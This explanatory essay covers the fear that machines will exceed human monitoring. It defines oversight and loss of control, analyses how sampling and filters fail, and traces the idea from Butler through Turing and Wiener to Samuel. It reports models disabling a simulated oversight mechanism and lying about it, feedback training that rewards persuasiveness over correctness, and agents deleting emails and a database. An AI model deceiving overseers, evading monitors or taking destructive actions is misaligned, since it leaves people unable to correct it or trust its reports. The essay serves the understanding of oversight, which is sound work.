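# The fear that machines will exceed human monitoring, and the claim that this could bring extinction or war

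## What does it mean for machines to exceed human monitoring?

Machines exceed human monitoring when they become too fast, too complex or too numerous for people to watch. People have expected this for more than a century, and some scientists go further, claiming that it could lead to human extinction or a massive war. A reader can accept the expectation and still reject the claim. The literature on artificial intelligence (AI) uses the same words for different things, so judging either idea requires defining a few terms.

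### The terms

Monitoring here means that people see and understand what a machine is doing soon enough to correct it. Someone watching a screen may see what the machine does without understanding it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped control, cites cases from armed conflict in which officers approved the outputs of an AI targeting system in as little as twenty seconds. The officers saw every output but neither examined nor understood how the system had classified its targets, so they were not monitoring it in this sense.

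Oversight is monitoring together with the power to stop or change the machine. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it by the same two parts, and they warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Oversight can fail even when monitoring succeeds. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) mention a director at Meta who watched her AI agent delete all her emails.

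An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as running code or using websites. It plans a step, takes it, observes the result and repeats. Someone checking a chatbot's answer to a single question has one thing to review, but an agent may have taken many actions by the time anyone looks, some of them irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines agents in its glossary as pursuing goals "with little to no human oversight".

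Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Pursues" here describes only behaviour and does not imply awareness or desire.

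Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition that covers *any* cognitive work. Monitoring can fail long before AI reaches that point, because even an unintelligent program can produce output faster than a person can read it.

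Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system whose actions they reject. Sources differ most on how to define this term. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could include a loss that lasts only a few hours. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that there must be no clear path to regaining control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the field's definitions, found no consensus and proposed three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and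 perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in extinction. One expert may therefore say that loss of control has already happened, and another that it is far off, even if they agree on the facts.

### Four ways monitoring can fail

A machine may act faster than people can react. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists this as a hazard and compares the machine's speed with the total time people need to detect a problem and intervene. If an agent can wipe a database in two seconds, and its supervisor needs thirty seconds to notice and ten more to reach the off switch, the supervisor can't stop it in time, however well they understand the agent. The mathematician Norbert Wiener based his warning about machines largely on this point. The usual remedy is to respond automatically, without waiting for a person to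 decide. For accidents of this kind, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends measures that work like a circuit breaker.

Even a slow machine can be impossible to monitor if its workings are too complex to understand. Today's AI models learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so there is no set of instructions to consult when one behaves oddly. Many models write out intermediate reasoning in ordinary language that supervisors can read. Reid and colleagues consider this one of the best tools available, but they caution that the written reasoning does not always match the strategy the model acts on. When several agents work together, their planning is also spread across many exchanges, with no single log of all of it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it can be impossible in practice to find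 out even why an agent chose a particular tool.

Machines may also exceed human monitoring through volume, when each action is slow and simple enough for a person to check but there are too many to review. Reid and colleagues describe how this affects reviewers. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, sets in early. Repeated requests for approval then wear down attention until approving becomes a reflex, and over a longer period reviewers may lose the skills the job requires. Outsiders may not notice any of this, because the reviewer is still there and still approving requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on how to scale *human* oversight to large volumes of AI output.

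Finally, a machine may conceal what it does. Bengio and colleagues define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not the machine intends it. They report laboratory tests in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when the researchers confronted them. Concealment can also emerge without such a prompt. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making more of the answers correct.

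The laboratory tests show that models can behave this way under pressure from an experimenter, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Still, concealment deserves separate treatment because the remedies for the other failures do not address it. Adding readers or slowing the machines gives people more opportunity to read the account, but the account is still misleading. Monitoring can even make the problem worse. Reid and colleagues warn that if developers train agents on a monitor's verdicts, they reward whatever escapes the monitor.

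### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions an hour, and one employee reads one action a minute, chosen at random. The employee reads 0.6% of the actions. Reading all of them at that pace would take 167 people.

If exactly one of the 10,000 actions is harmful, the chance that the employee reads it is also 0.6%. Now suppose a fault makes the agents take 100 harmful actions an hour. The employee has a 99.4% chance of missing each one, so the chance of missing all 100 is roughly 0.994 to the 100th power, or 55%. That leaves about a 45% chance of reading at least one. If the fault continues for an eight-hour shift, the chance of missing every harmful action falls below 1%. On average, the employee finds the first one after about an hour and forty minutes, by which time the agents have taken roughly 170 harmful actions.

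Random sampling catches faults that repeat but misses harmful actions that happen once. This is tolerable when each instance is small and reversible, as with a run of mistaken refunds, but sampling is almost useless against a single irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a set of records. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which halts or overrides an individual output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which involves studying a system's behaviour over days or weeks in order to redesign or retrain it. Random sampling works well for systemic oversight but very poorly for real-time oversight.

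The obvious improvement is a software filter that picks out suspicious actions. If it flags 1% of them, it sends the employee 100 an hour, which is 40 more than one person can read, and the backlog reaches 320 by the end of the shift. The chance that the employee reads a harmful action within the hour rises from 0.6% to 60% if the filter flags it, but drops to zero if the filter misses it, because the employee now reads only flagged actions. The company has in effect moved its trust from the agents to the filter, which is also a machine. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* counts it as a hazard when automated components alone decide which monitoring data reaches a human.

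A second employee would clear the backlog but would not relieve the strain on attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard program that sends its human reviewer five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the reviewer starts to approve everything. The employee in this example reads 480 actions a shift.

Reid and colleagues would instead sort the actions by consequence. Automated rules would handle low-risk, reversible actions, and a person would have to approve any that were high-impact or irreversible. If only 20 of the 10,000 actions were irreversible, the employee could check all of them in twenty minutes of the hour, and whether one got checked would no longer depend on luck. But it is difficult to know which 20 to check. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance,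 because companies use agents precisely for their flexibility.

All of these percentages are also upper limits, because they assume that the employee recognises a harmful action on reading it, which complexity and concealment prevent. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies measure how much their reviewers miss by planting known errors in the stream of actions and counting how many the reviewers find.

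### From failed monitoring to extinction or war

The larger claim is that monitoring could fail, that harmful actions would then go uncorrected, and that this could lead to extinction or war. Any of these steps might not happen, even if the earlier ones did.

Monitoring can fail without causing harm. The company above could read none of its agents' actions and still come to no harm if the agents did what their users wanted or had no access to anything important. Backups and spending limits contain damage even when nobody is watching. People also sometimes see harm clearly but cannot correct it, because they lack the authority or because so much depends on the system that they cannot safely switch it off.

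Harm can also go uncorrected and stay small. Reid and colleagues cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database, which was serious for its owner but far from a catastrophe. For the severe scenarios, Bengio and colleagues name three conditions: AI systems that can undermine human control, a tendency to use their capabilities to do so, and a deployment that gives them the access and opportunity. Stix and colleagues add that a malfunction in a system with a powerful enough position could also trigger such a scenario, even without misalignment.

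According to Bengio and colleagues, some sceptics argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, while others argue that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Evidence that monitoring is failing bears only on the second argument.

Two people who agree that monitoring will fail can still differ widely on the risk of extinction, depending on how likely they think uncorrected harm is to cause it. To use invented numbers, suppose both are certain that monitoring will fail and see a 50% chance that large-scale harm then goes uncorrected. If one gives such harm a 1% chance of ending in extinction, multiplying the three probabilities gives an overall risk of 0.5%. If the other gives it a 50% chance, the overall risk is 25%, fifty times higher.

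Extinction, the death of every human being, is only one of the feared outcomes. Another is disempowerment, a permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, with or without mass death. This can happen without an AI rebelling. Bengio and colleagues describe a "passive" loss of control, in which societies come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that human control gradually disappears. A lesser catastrophe leaves survivors who can recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a disaster catastrophic once it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, citing the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as precedents. It reserves "existential" for outcomes from which humanity never recovers its potential, which include both extinction and permanent disempowerment. A probability of existential catastrophe in this sense therefore includes futures in which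 people survive, although readers can easily take it for the probability that everyone dies.

AI could lead to war in two ways. Machines could start one, if a weapon, warning system or agent commits or prompts a first hostile act that people did not choose, or chose because of false information. This would be a failure of monitoring. Governments could also fight each other over who possesses or controls AI. For example, one might bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from building a superintelligence first. Such a war could happen even if every machine involved were perfectly monitored, and reliable control might even make AI seem more worth fighting over.

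## Who first expected machines to escape human oversight?

Samuel Butler, an Englishman who farmed sheep in New Zealand, was probably the first writer to argue at length that machines would come to rule people. He did so in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed on 13 June 1863. Most of those who took up the idea over the next ninety years wrote fiction. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, told a radio audience to expect machines to take control, and he cited Butler.

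Butler was probably the first to expect machines to escape human oversight. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) begins its history of self-reproducing, evolving machines with him, but its search was mainly in English, so there may be earlier examples. Parts of the idea are older. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein stops work on a mate for his creature because he fears their descendants would endanger the human species, though the creature is not a machine. In 1833 the German inventor John Adolphus Etzler proposed machines that make more machines, which he thought would end work and bring paradise. According to the *Afterword* (2024) to Taylor and Dorin's book, his financial plan assumed that the number of machines would grow tenfold every year, which would turn one machine into a million in six years. He does not seem to have worried about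 how people would monitor so many.

### Butler's letter and *Erewhon*

Butler read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he reached New Zealand and applied it to machinery. He argued that machines had advanced from the lever to the giant steamship Great Eastern while animals and plants had barely changed. People kept the useful designs and dropped the rest, which did for machines what natural selection does for living things. They also kept adding "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to serve machines as intellect serves humans, and he concluded that people were building their own successors.

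Butler predicted that machines would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, rather than drive them extinct. Machines would treat people kindly because they would need someone to fuel, repair and build them. Today this would be called disempowerment. The protection would last only until machines could reproduce without human help, and Butler pointed out that machines were already making other machines.

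In Butler's letter, people can see that more of them tend machines every day, but they have lost the power to stop. Butler calls for "war to the death" against every machine, then adds that if this is impossible, people are already enslaved. The argument is clever, but people can be unable to give something up without being ruled by it, as a city is with its water pipes. Butler also needs machines to acquire aims of their own, and he supports that only with an analogy to evolution.

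Butler recalled in a later preface that the letter was the first part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872) that he wrote. The people of Erewhon have destroyed most of their machinery because a scholar persuaded them that it would supplant humanity, and the machine chapters present his treatise. Here the driving force is economic, because people profit from each improvement and so spend enormous labour on making machines "breed better and better". The machines go from servants to masters by steps too small to notice. The scholar thinks humanity would die out within six weeks if every machine vanished, along with the knowledge of how to make them. He also fears that machines will make strength and skill matter so little that the human body degenerates.

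Butler answered the objection that no machine builds a copy of itself by arguing that a whole society of machines might reproduce together. He compared this to plants that need bees to pollinate them and to ant colonies, in which only some members breed. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, sets out his argument.

*Erewhon*, unlike the letter, describes how monitoring could fail. When people come to depend on machines through small, profitable steps, no single step gives an observer reason to raise the alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls much the same process "passive" loss of control.

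It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this. *Erewhon* is a satire, and in 1865 he had published a letter arguing nearly the opposite, that machines are extra limbs which improve the people who use them. Some reviewers took the machine chapters as mockery of Darwin, but Butler denied that he meant them that way in the preface to the second edition. E. M. Forster, who admired him, described his technique as "muddling up the actual and the impossible" until the reader can't tell them apart.

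George Eliot added the idea of extinction. In *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), her narrator imagines machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They take the jobs of the unskilled and eventually those of the cleverest, while human bodies turn "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" and the species dies out, leaving the planet to machines without consciousness. Eliot gives this view to a gloomy character arguing with a cheerful one, so it is fictional speculation rather than her own forecast. Butler thought she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*, though Taylor and Dorin point out that she knew the science well enough to have reached the idea independently.

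### Forster's Machine and Čapek's robots

In Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms while a worldwide Machine supplies everything they need. Nobody understands the whole Machine any longer. A "mending apparatus" repairs it, and when that apparatus breaks down, the Machine fails and the civilisation that depends on it collapses. The cause is the Machine's complexity rather than any hostile purpose. Some people survive on the surface, so humanity does not go extinct. Forster wrote the story as a warning and acknowledged Butler's influence.

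Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) gave English the word "robot". His robots are living workers, made from biochemical parts, who take over human jobs and serve as soldiers. They do most of the work in the factory that makes them, and people hold only the senior posts. One of the factory's scientists experiments with giving them more human feelings, such as pain and irritability. The robots come to despise their masters and revolt, by which time human births have mysteriously collapsed, and only one man survives.

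In *R.U.R.*, oversight fails partly because people don't watch each other. A scientist changes the product, and his colleagues don't grasp what the change means until the robots have surrounded the building. Čapek also imagines a safeguard. The robots cannot make more of their kind without a secret formula, which the factory keeps in a safe. The besieged humans plan to bargain with it, then learn that one of their own party has burned it. Of the writers Taylor and Dorin reviewed, only Čapek seriously explores whether people could control how robots reproduce. Butler and the physicist J. D. Bernal thought such control would probably mean giving up technology altogether.

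### Stories and forecasts between the wars

Cheap American science fiction magazines spread the theme from the 1920s on. The stories below, all fiction, come from the *Afterword* and another chapter of the same book, *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*.

| Year | Story | How control is lost | What happens to the makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Edmond Hamilton, *The Metal Giants* | An inventor goes into hospital, leaving an artificial brain unattended | Giants built by the brain attack nearby towns |
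| 1929 | S. Fowler Wright, *Automata* | Machines stop needing human servicing and design their own offspring | Extinction |
| 1932 | John W. Campbell, *The Last Evolution* | Machines redesign themselves to fight off alien invaders | The invasion ends the human race; a machine survives |
| 1935 | John W. Campbell, *The Machine* | A self-improving machine meets every need | A human-like race loses its intelligence and ability to cope, and the machine leaves for its own good |
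| 1936 | Henry Hasse, *He Who Shrank* | Fewer and fewer controllers remain, then none; one machine improves itself, perhaps secretly | They flee their planet |

Humans go extinct in two of the five, but Wright alone blames the machines. He suggests that only a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery could have prevented it, a remedy Butler had also proposed. Hasse comes closest to present-day worries about monitoring, because his bird-like people deliberately remove the last human-style supervisors, as the crowning achievement of automation, and a machine then conceals its growth. Hamilton's artificial brain is more careful than its inventor, giving its metal giants some intelligence but too little to rebel.

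Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) was a hopeful forecast by a working scientist. He expected people to increasingly replace their bodies with artificial parts and to live in self-reproducing globes in space. He also expected them to create artificial life, but assumed they would keep it under control and not let it evolve freely outside experiments, so his forecast includes no failure of monitoring. He did foresee trouble from human psychology, including the "distaste and hatred" that mechanisation had already provoked.

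The idea also reached the general press. Winston Churchill mentioned *R.U.R.* in "Fifty Years Hence", a 1931 essay for the Strand Magazine, and wrote that mankind "is moving too fast to stop". He worried less about rebellious machines than about science advancing faster than human kindness. On 5 December 1935, The Press published a retrospective article, archived on Papers Past, that described Butler's letter as the most notable of his contributions to the paper.

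Opinion surveys about computers came only later, and earlier press and fiction show which ideas circulated but not how many people were afraid. Book sales are also a poor measure of fear. Butler's *Erewhon* first appeared anonymously, and many readers took it for a sequel to a popular Edward Bulwer-Lytton novel. Sales fell by 90 percent when Butler was named as the author two months later, so much of the early demand had little to do with machines. Magazine editors also had a reason to prefer stories about machine revolts to stories about uneventful cooperation.

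### Turing's forecast

Scientists began to dispute the question when the first electronic computers appeared. In November 1946 the physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to The Times that such machines could do only what their operators told them to do. Turing replied in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He agreed that people had so far used computers only for jobs that the user fully understood, but asked whether this always had to be the case.

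Turing's alternative was a machine that learned from experience, as a child does. In 1950 he added that the machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. He accepted this failure of monitoring, which came from the machine's complexity, as a normal feature of the design. The economist Alfred Marshall had sketched a learning machine made of wheels and bands in about 1867, but he described it only to a Cambridge discussion club, and the paper was not published until 1994.

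Much of the hostility to Turing came before his forecast of a takeover. On 9 June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in a public lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing told The Times that the comparison was a little unfair, since another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. A Catholic priest then wrote to the paper, and the British Medical Journal followed with an editorial. According to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024), the letter and the editorial both invoked *Erewhon* as a dystopia and urged scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's research. Jefferson also had political fears, as he thought the idea of mechanical thought suited dogmas hostile to human happiness and eroded religious belief.

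Two years later, Turing (1951) used *Erewhon* himself in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC discussion programme The '51 Society. He asked his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. Intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, he said, but he thought they were probably mistaken, because there would be plenty to do in "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". Once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way Butler had described.

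The people in this forecast still try to monitor the machines but can't keep up. Turing predicted neither extinction nor war. In another broadcast, on 15 May 1951, he said that even if switching off the power at strategic moments kept machines subservient, humans would feel "greatly humbled". He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that, if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

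The weak step in Turing's argument is from intelligence to control. In these passages he argued that machines would be more intelligent than people, but not that they would have the access or the tendency to overrule them. His critics mostly did not address this gap. Hartree and Jefferson denied that computers could originate anything or truly think, so they disputed the assumption Turing had asked his audience to grant, not what would follow if it were true.

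Scholars disagree about whether Turing meant this as a forecast. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called it "comic-strip stuff". Gonçalves reads it as irony with a serious point. That reading fits the evidence better, because although Turing joked constantly, he returned to the subject year after year and attached a rough timescale to it. He was partly mocking the intellectuals in his audience, who expected machines to replace everyone except themselves.

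Some of Turing's fellow scientists also came to see Butler as more than a satirist. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, visited Turing in Manchester in 1950. In 1953 Shannon called the machine chapters of *Erewhon* "disturbingly prophetic". The mathematician Norbert Wiener drew on Butler in his own warnings.

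## What did Norbert Wiener argue, and did Arthur Samuel refute him?

Norbert Wiener argued in 1960 that people can lose control of a machine, even if it never rebels, simply because it acts faster than they can understand it and pursues a goal they stated badly. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Samuel was right that machines have no will, but Wiener's main argument does not require them to have one. Samuel's reply works better against a secondary argument in which Wiener compares machines to slaves.

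Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He first presented the argument in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and published it in the journal Science the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960).

### Why understanding can come too late

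Wiener rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it. He also rejected the conclusion many people drew from it, that they could step in and change a machine's course whenever they liked. That conclusion had led them to dismiss Butler's warnings. Four months later, Samuel defended the original belief in the same journal.

Wiener conceded that people might eventually be able to understand any machine. But he argued that a machine no more intelligent than a person can finish its task long before anyone works out how it did so, and by then criticism is useless. His example was a car that hits a wall before the driver can react and stop it.

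Being able to stop a machine is therefore not enough, because people also need to know when to stop it. Wiener compared paralysis with ataxia, in which the muscles and motor nerves may be healthy but the patient cannot sense the body's position and so falls over. Someone with an off switch but no timely information has much the same problem.

Wiener also imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from making unsellable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The loss depends on the daily surplus multiplied by the delay. If the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 60,000, it has 7.2 million unsold bottles after 180 days, but a weekly stock count would reveal the problem at 280,000. The owner's slowness to check is more of a problem here than the machine's speed. Checking more often is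 an easy remedy, but it does not help when a single action does all the damage.

### The checkers program

Wiener's main evidence that machines can surpass their designers was Samuel's own checkers (draughts) program. The program scored every legal move on factors such as how many squares a player commands, how freely the pieces can move and how many pieces each side has. In his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener explained that the program then reviewed past games and changed the weight of each factor to favour the kinds of position that had led to wins.

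He gave 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as possible weights for command, mobility and pieces. Suppose one move gains two units of command and nothing else, while another gains one of command, one of mobility and two of pieces. With weights of 9:4:4, the moves score 18 and 21, so the program plays the second. With 10:3:2, they score 20 and 17, so it plays the first. In both cases, the programmer has not chosen the move.

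Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that his program took 8 or 10 hours of machine time to learn to play better than he did. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors, without specifying how much each factor mattered or whether it counted for or against a player.

Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. That is true only if "completely" is read strictly. Samuel could not predict his checkers program well enough to beat it, but it waited for his moves and he could end the game at any time. Wiener added in the book that Samuel was no expert at checkers, and that he learned to beat the program again after some instruction and practice. The example supports the narrower conclusion that a maker may not foresee what a learning program will do. Wiener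 thought this mattered because people most need foresight when a machine's actions have side effects outside the game, and they need it while there is still time to intervene.

### Machines that do exactly what people ask

The other half of Wiener's argument is about goals, and he illustrated it with stories about magic. A sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to fetch water, cannot make it stop and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. In both stories the magic grants the request as worded. Wiener warned that when a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to interfere, they must make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

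He applied this to nuclear war. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They could not learn from experience, because humanity would probably not survive enough nuclear wars for them to learn from, and the weapons would change in the meantime. They would have to learn from war games, where somebody has to define winning. If that definition differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation to win by the rules of the game.

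Suppose a war game awards three points for each enemy base destroyed and subtracts one for each city lost. Holding fire scores zero. An exchange that destroys 20 bases and 30 cities scores 60 minus 30, or 30 points, so a machine that maximises points will launch. The machine has calculated correctly, but the rule wrongly treats a base as worth three cities.

Today's researchers would call this misalignment. Of these examples, only the war machine threatens a whole nation, because somebody has connected it to nuclear weapons. The bottle factory also has a badly chosen goal and is corrected late, but at worst it bankrupts its owner. Wiener explains how a machine can go wrong without anyone stopping it, but how much harm it does depends on what it controls.

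### Wiener's other warnings

Wiener had made the point about goals more than a decade earlier. In *The Machine Age* (1949), he predicted that machines would do what people asked, even if they should have asked for something else. He also foresaw factories almost without employees and an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". He concluded that people could be humble and live well with machines, or they could "be arrogant and die". The New York Times had invited him to write about the coming age of machines. Its Sunday editor, Lester Markel, asked for and received a rewrite, but the paper never printed the essay. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found it in the MIT archives in December 2012, and Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, quotes parts of it.

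In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener added that people would hand over such decisions partly to escape blame. He compared this to giving a firing squad some blank cartridges, and expected whoever pushed the button in a nuclear war to ease their conscience in a similar way.

The book also discussed failsafe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of bursting. Wiener considered them necessary, but of little use against a danger that nobody has recognised. He preferred to keep people involved throughout a task, with an expert translator correcting a translating machine and a doctor completing a diagnosis that a machine had helped with. He would not have wanted to ride in the first automatically steered car without a handle for taking over.

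These proposals fit the first half of his argument, since a person who checks intermediate results learns of trouble earlier. They work less well where the machine is used for its speed. An officer facing a missile attack doesn't have the afternoon that a translator can spend on a difficult page.

Wiener last discussed war in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview that U.S. News & World Report published on 24 February 1964, a few weeks before he died. The interviewer asked whether machines could declare war and doom all mankind. "If we let them," Wiener answered, adding that they would not do so unless people set them up to. He blamed "intellectual laziness" for the danger. He said that if people allowed machines to become smarter than themselves, the result would be suicide rather than murder. He did not expect machines to learn more than people for a long time, if ever.

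This is much weaker than a forecast of extinction, because Wiener described a disaster that people could avoid. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he named overpopulation, not machines, as the most serious danger of the moment. But he did not think avoiding the disaster would be easy. He told the magazine that nobody could destroy the knowledge of how to build computers, and that he had no doubt somebody was already considering learning machines for the decision to launch. He wanted computers to help leaders see the consequences of pushing the button, and especially to help them know when *not* to push it.

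### Samuel's reply

Samuel's reply appeared in Science on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in. Any intentions it appears to have, he said, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer set. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is also an illusion.

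Samuel had written the program that Wiener used as evidence, so he had considered machines that learn. Burck (1964) presented Samuel's case at greater length in a Fortune article, *Will the computer outwit man?* Samuel expected programs to rewrite their own rules, and machines to design more powerful machines. But he insisted that somebody would first have to show them how, which would take more understanding than the machine had. He therefore thought people would stay ahead of machines, because human understanding had to advance first.

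Samuel allowed one possible exception, an artificial brain as complex as a human one, which might act independently. He put the chance of building it at about the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

In this fuller form, the reply would answer Wiener's point about delay as well as the idea of rebellion. If people have to understand a machine before they can build it, they will already understand it when it starts running.

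### Does Wiener's argument need a machine with a will?

Wiener's argument applies to the car, the bottle factory and the war machine even though none of them has desires. Samuel's description fits the war machine, whose intentions are those its programmers specified in advance, but the machine is dangerous because it follows that specification. Samuel wrote as if what people specify and what they intend were the same, whereas these programmers specified points as the goal when they wanted their country to survive.

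The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, made a related point in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He answered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain by observing that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated. A missile aimed at the wrong ship will pursue it just as well as it would the right one.

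Besides his arguments about delay and badly stated goals, Wiener argued that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He suggested that a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome must often have ended up directing a duller master, and that Butler's catastrophe of machine dominance would come nearer as machines improved. Unlike his other arguments, this one requires machines to have something like a will. The slave takes charge because his wishes differ from his master's, and Wiener gave no reason why a more capable machine should acquire wishes of its own. Samuel's objection therefore succeeds against this argument, at least as Wiener stated it.

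### Does a learning program produce only what people put in?

Samuel was right if "put in" means that a program's behaviour follows from its instructions and the data it receives. This is true even of programs that learn, but it is also true of every programming error, so it offers little reassurance. "Put in" can also mean that somebody knew what the program would do. Wiener answered that if Samuel had foreseen all the habits his program would develop, he should have had no difficulty beating it. Samuel's 1959 paper supports Wiener here, since it reports that the correct weights were unknown when learning began.

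Good believed the saying that computers do only what people program them to do had "begun to wear thin". Programs had already found better mathematical proofs than their programmers would have thought of. One proved that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image, without drawing any extra lines.

Samuel denied that any of this made the machine superior. According to Burck, he said his program won through memory, accuracy and speed, and used no technique a person could not know. In a few seconds it did an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He meant this to be reassuring, but he conceded most of what Wiener's argument needed. If checking an analysis takes years and the machine acts on it within seconds, it hardly matters that a person could understand it in principle.

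Samuel's remaining claim is that people must understand more than the machines they instruct. This is plausible for a program in which somebody writes every rule. But the maker of a learning program has to understand only how it learns, not what it has learned. Samuel knew how to adjust the weights without knowing which weights were right. He could print them out and study them afterwards because his list of factors was short. That is not practical with today's AI models, and this part of his case has held up the worst.

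Samuel's point about responsibility has held up better. If a machine's purposes come from people, so do the mistakes in those purposes, and blaming the machine excuses its owners. Wiener agreed, as his remark about suicide shows, though the tone of their exchange suggests a wider disagreement.

### How the press treated the dispute

Wiener's lecture and article made headlines. According to Pessimists Archive, some coverage presented him as a new and better educated Samuel Butler. The comparison flattered him, but it also drew attention to the idea of machines ruling people, which was the part of his argument that Arthur Samuel could most easily answer.

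U.S. News & World Report ran its interview alongside the views of Robert Fano, an MIT engineer who directed a large computing project. Fano thought that trying to stop computers was like trying to stop a river, and that people should build dams to control the flow. He also compared a computer to a knife, which is dangerous only in irresponsible hands. The knife comparison leaves out Wiener's main worry, that a machine can keep acting when no one is watching it.

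In October 1964, Burck covered the question in Fortune without naming Wiener. He discussed a more recent warning in Science by David L. Johnson, of the University of Washington, and Arthur L. Kobler, a psychologist in Seattle. They feared that people would treat a computer's neat answers as complete, and that military systems would react before the people nominally in charge had time to judge. The second fear is Wiener's argument about speed, applied to the same weapons, and like his, it does not mention machines having a will.

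Burck called these warnings one-sided and complained that they came from supposition rather than experience, though he granted that only fools would ignore them. He reported that military experts were already studying the problem of speed. In business, he argued, competition would protect people, because smarter rivals would easily beat a company that left its judgement to a machine.

Competition discourages bad decisions when their effects show up in a company's accounts and other companies survive to learn from them, but the survivors of a nuclear war would not get another chance to apply the lesson. Competition can also discourage caution. If human checks are slow and seldom find anything, a company that drops them will usually do better than its rivals until something goes wrong that the checks would have caught.

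### Samuel's verdict in 1981

Samuel returned to the subject two decades later, when the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on a milder paper that Wiener had written in 1952. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981, file dated 3 March) praised that paper as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article. He wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and found it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified" and computers contribute so much to human progress.

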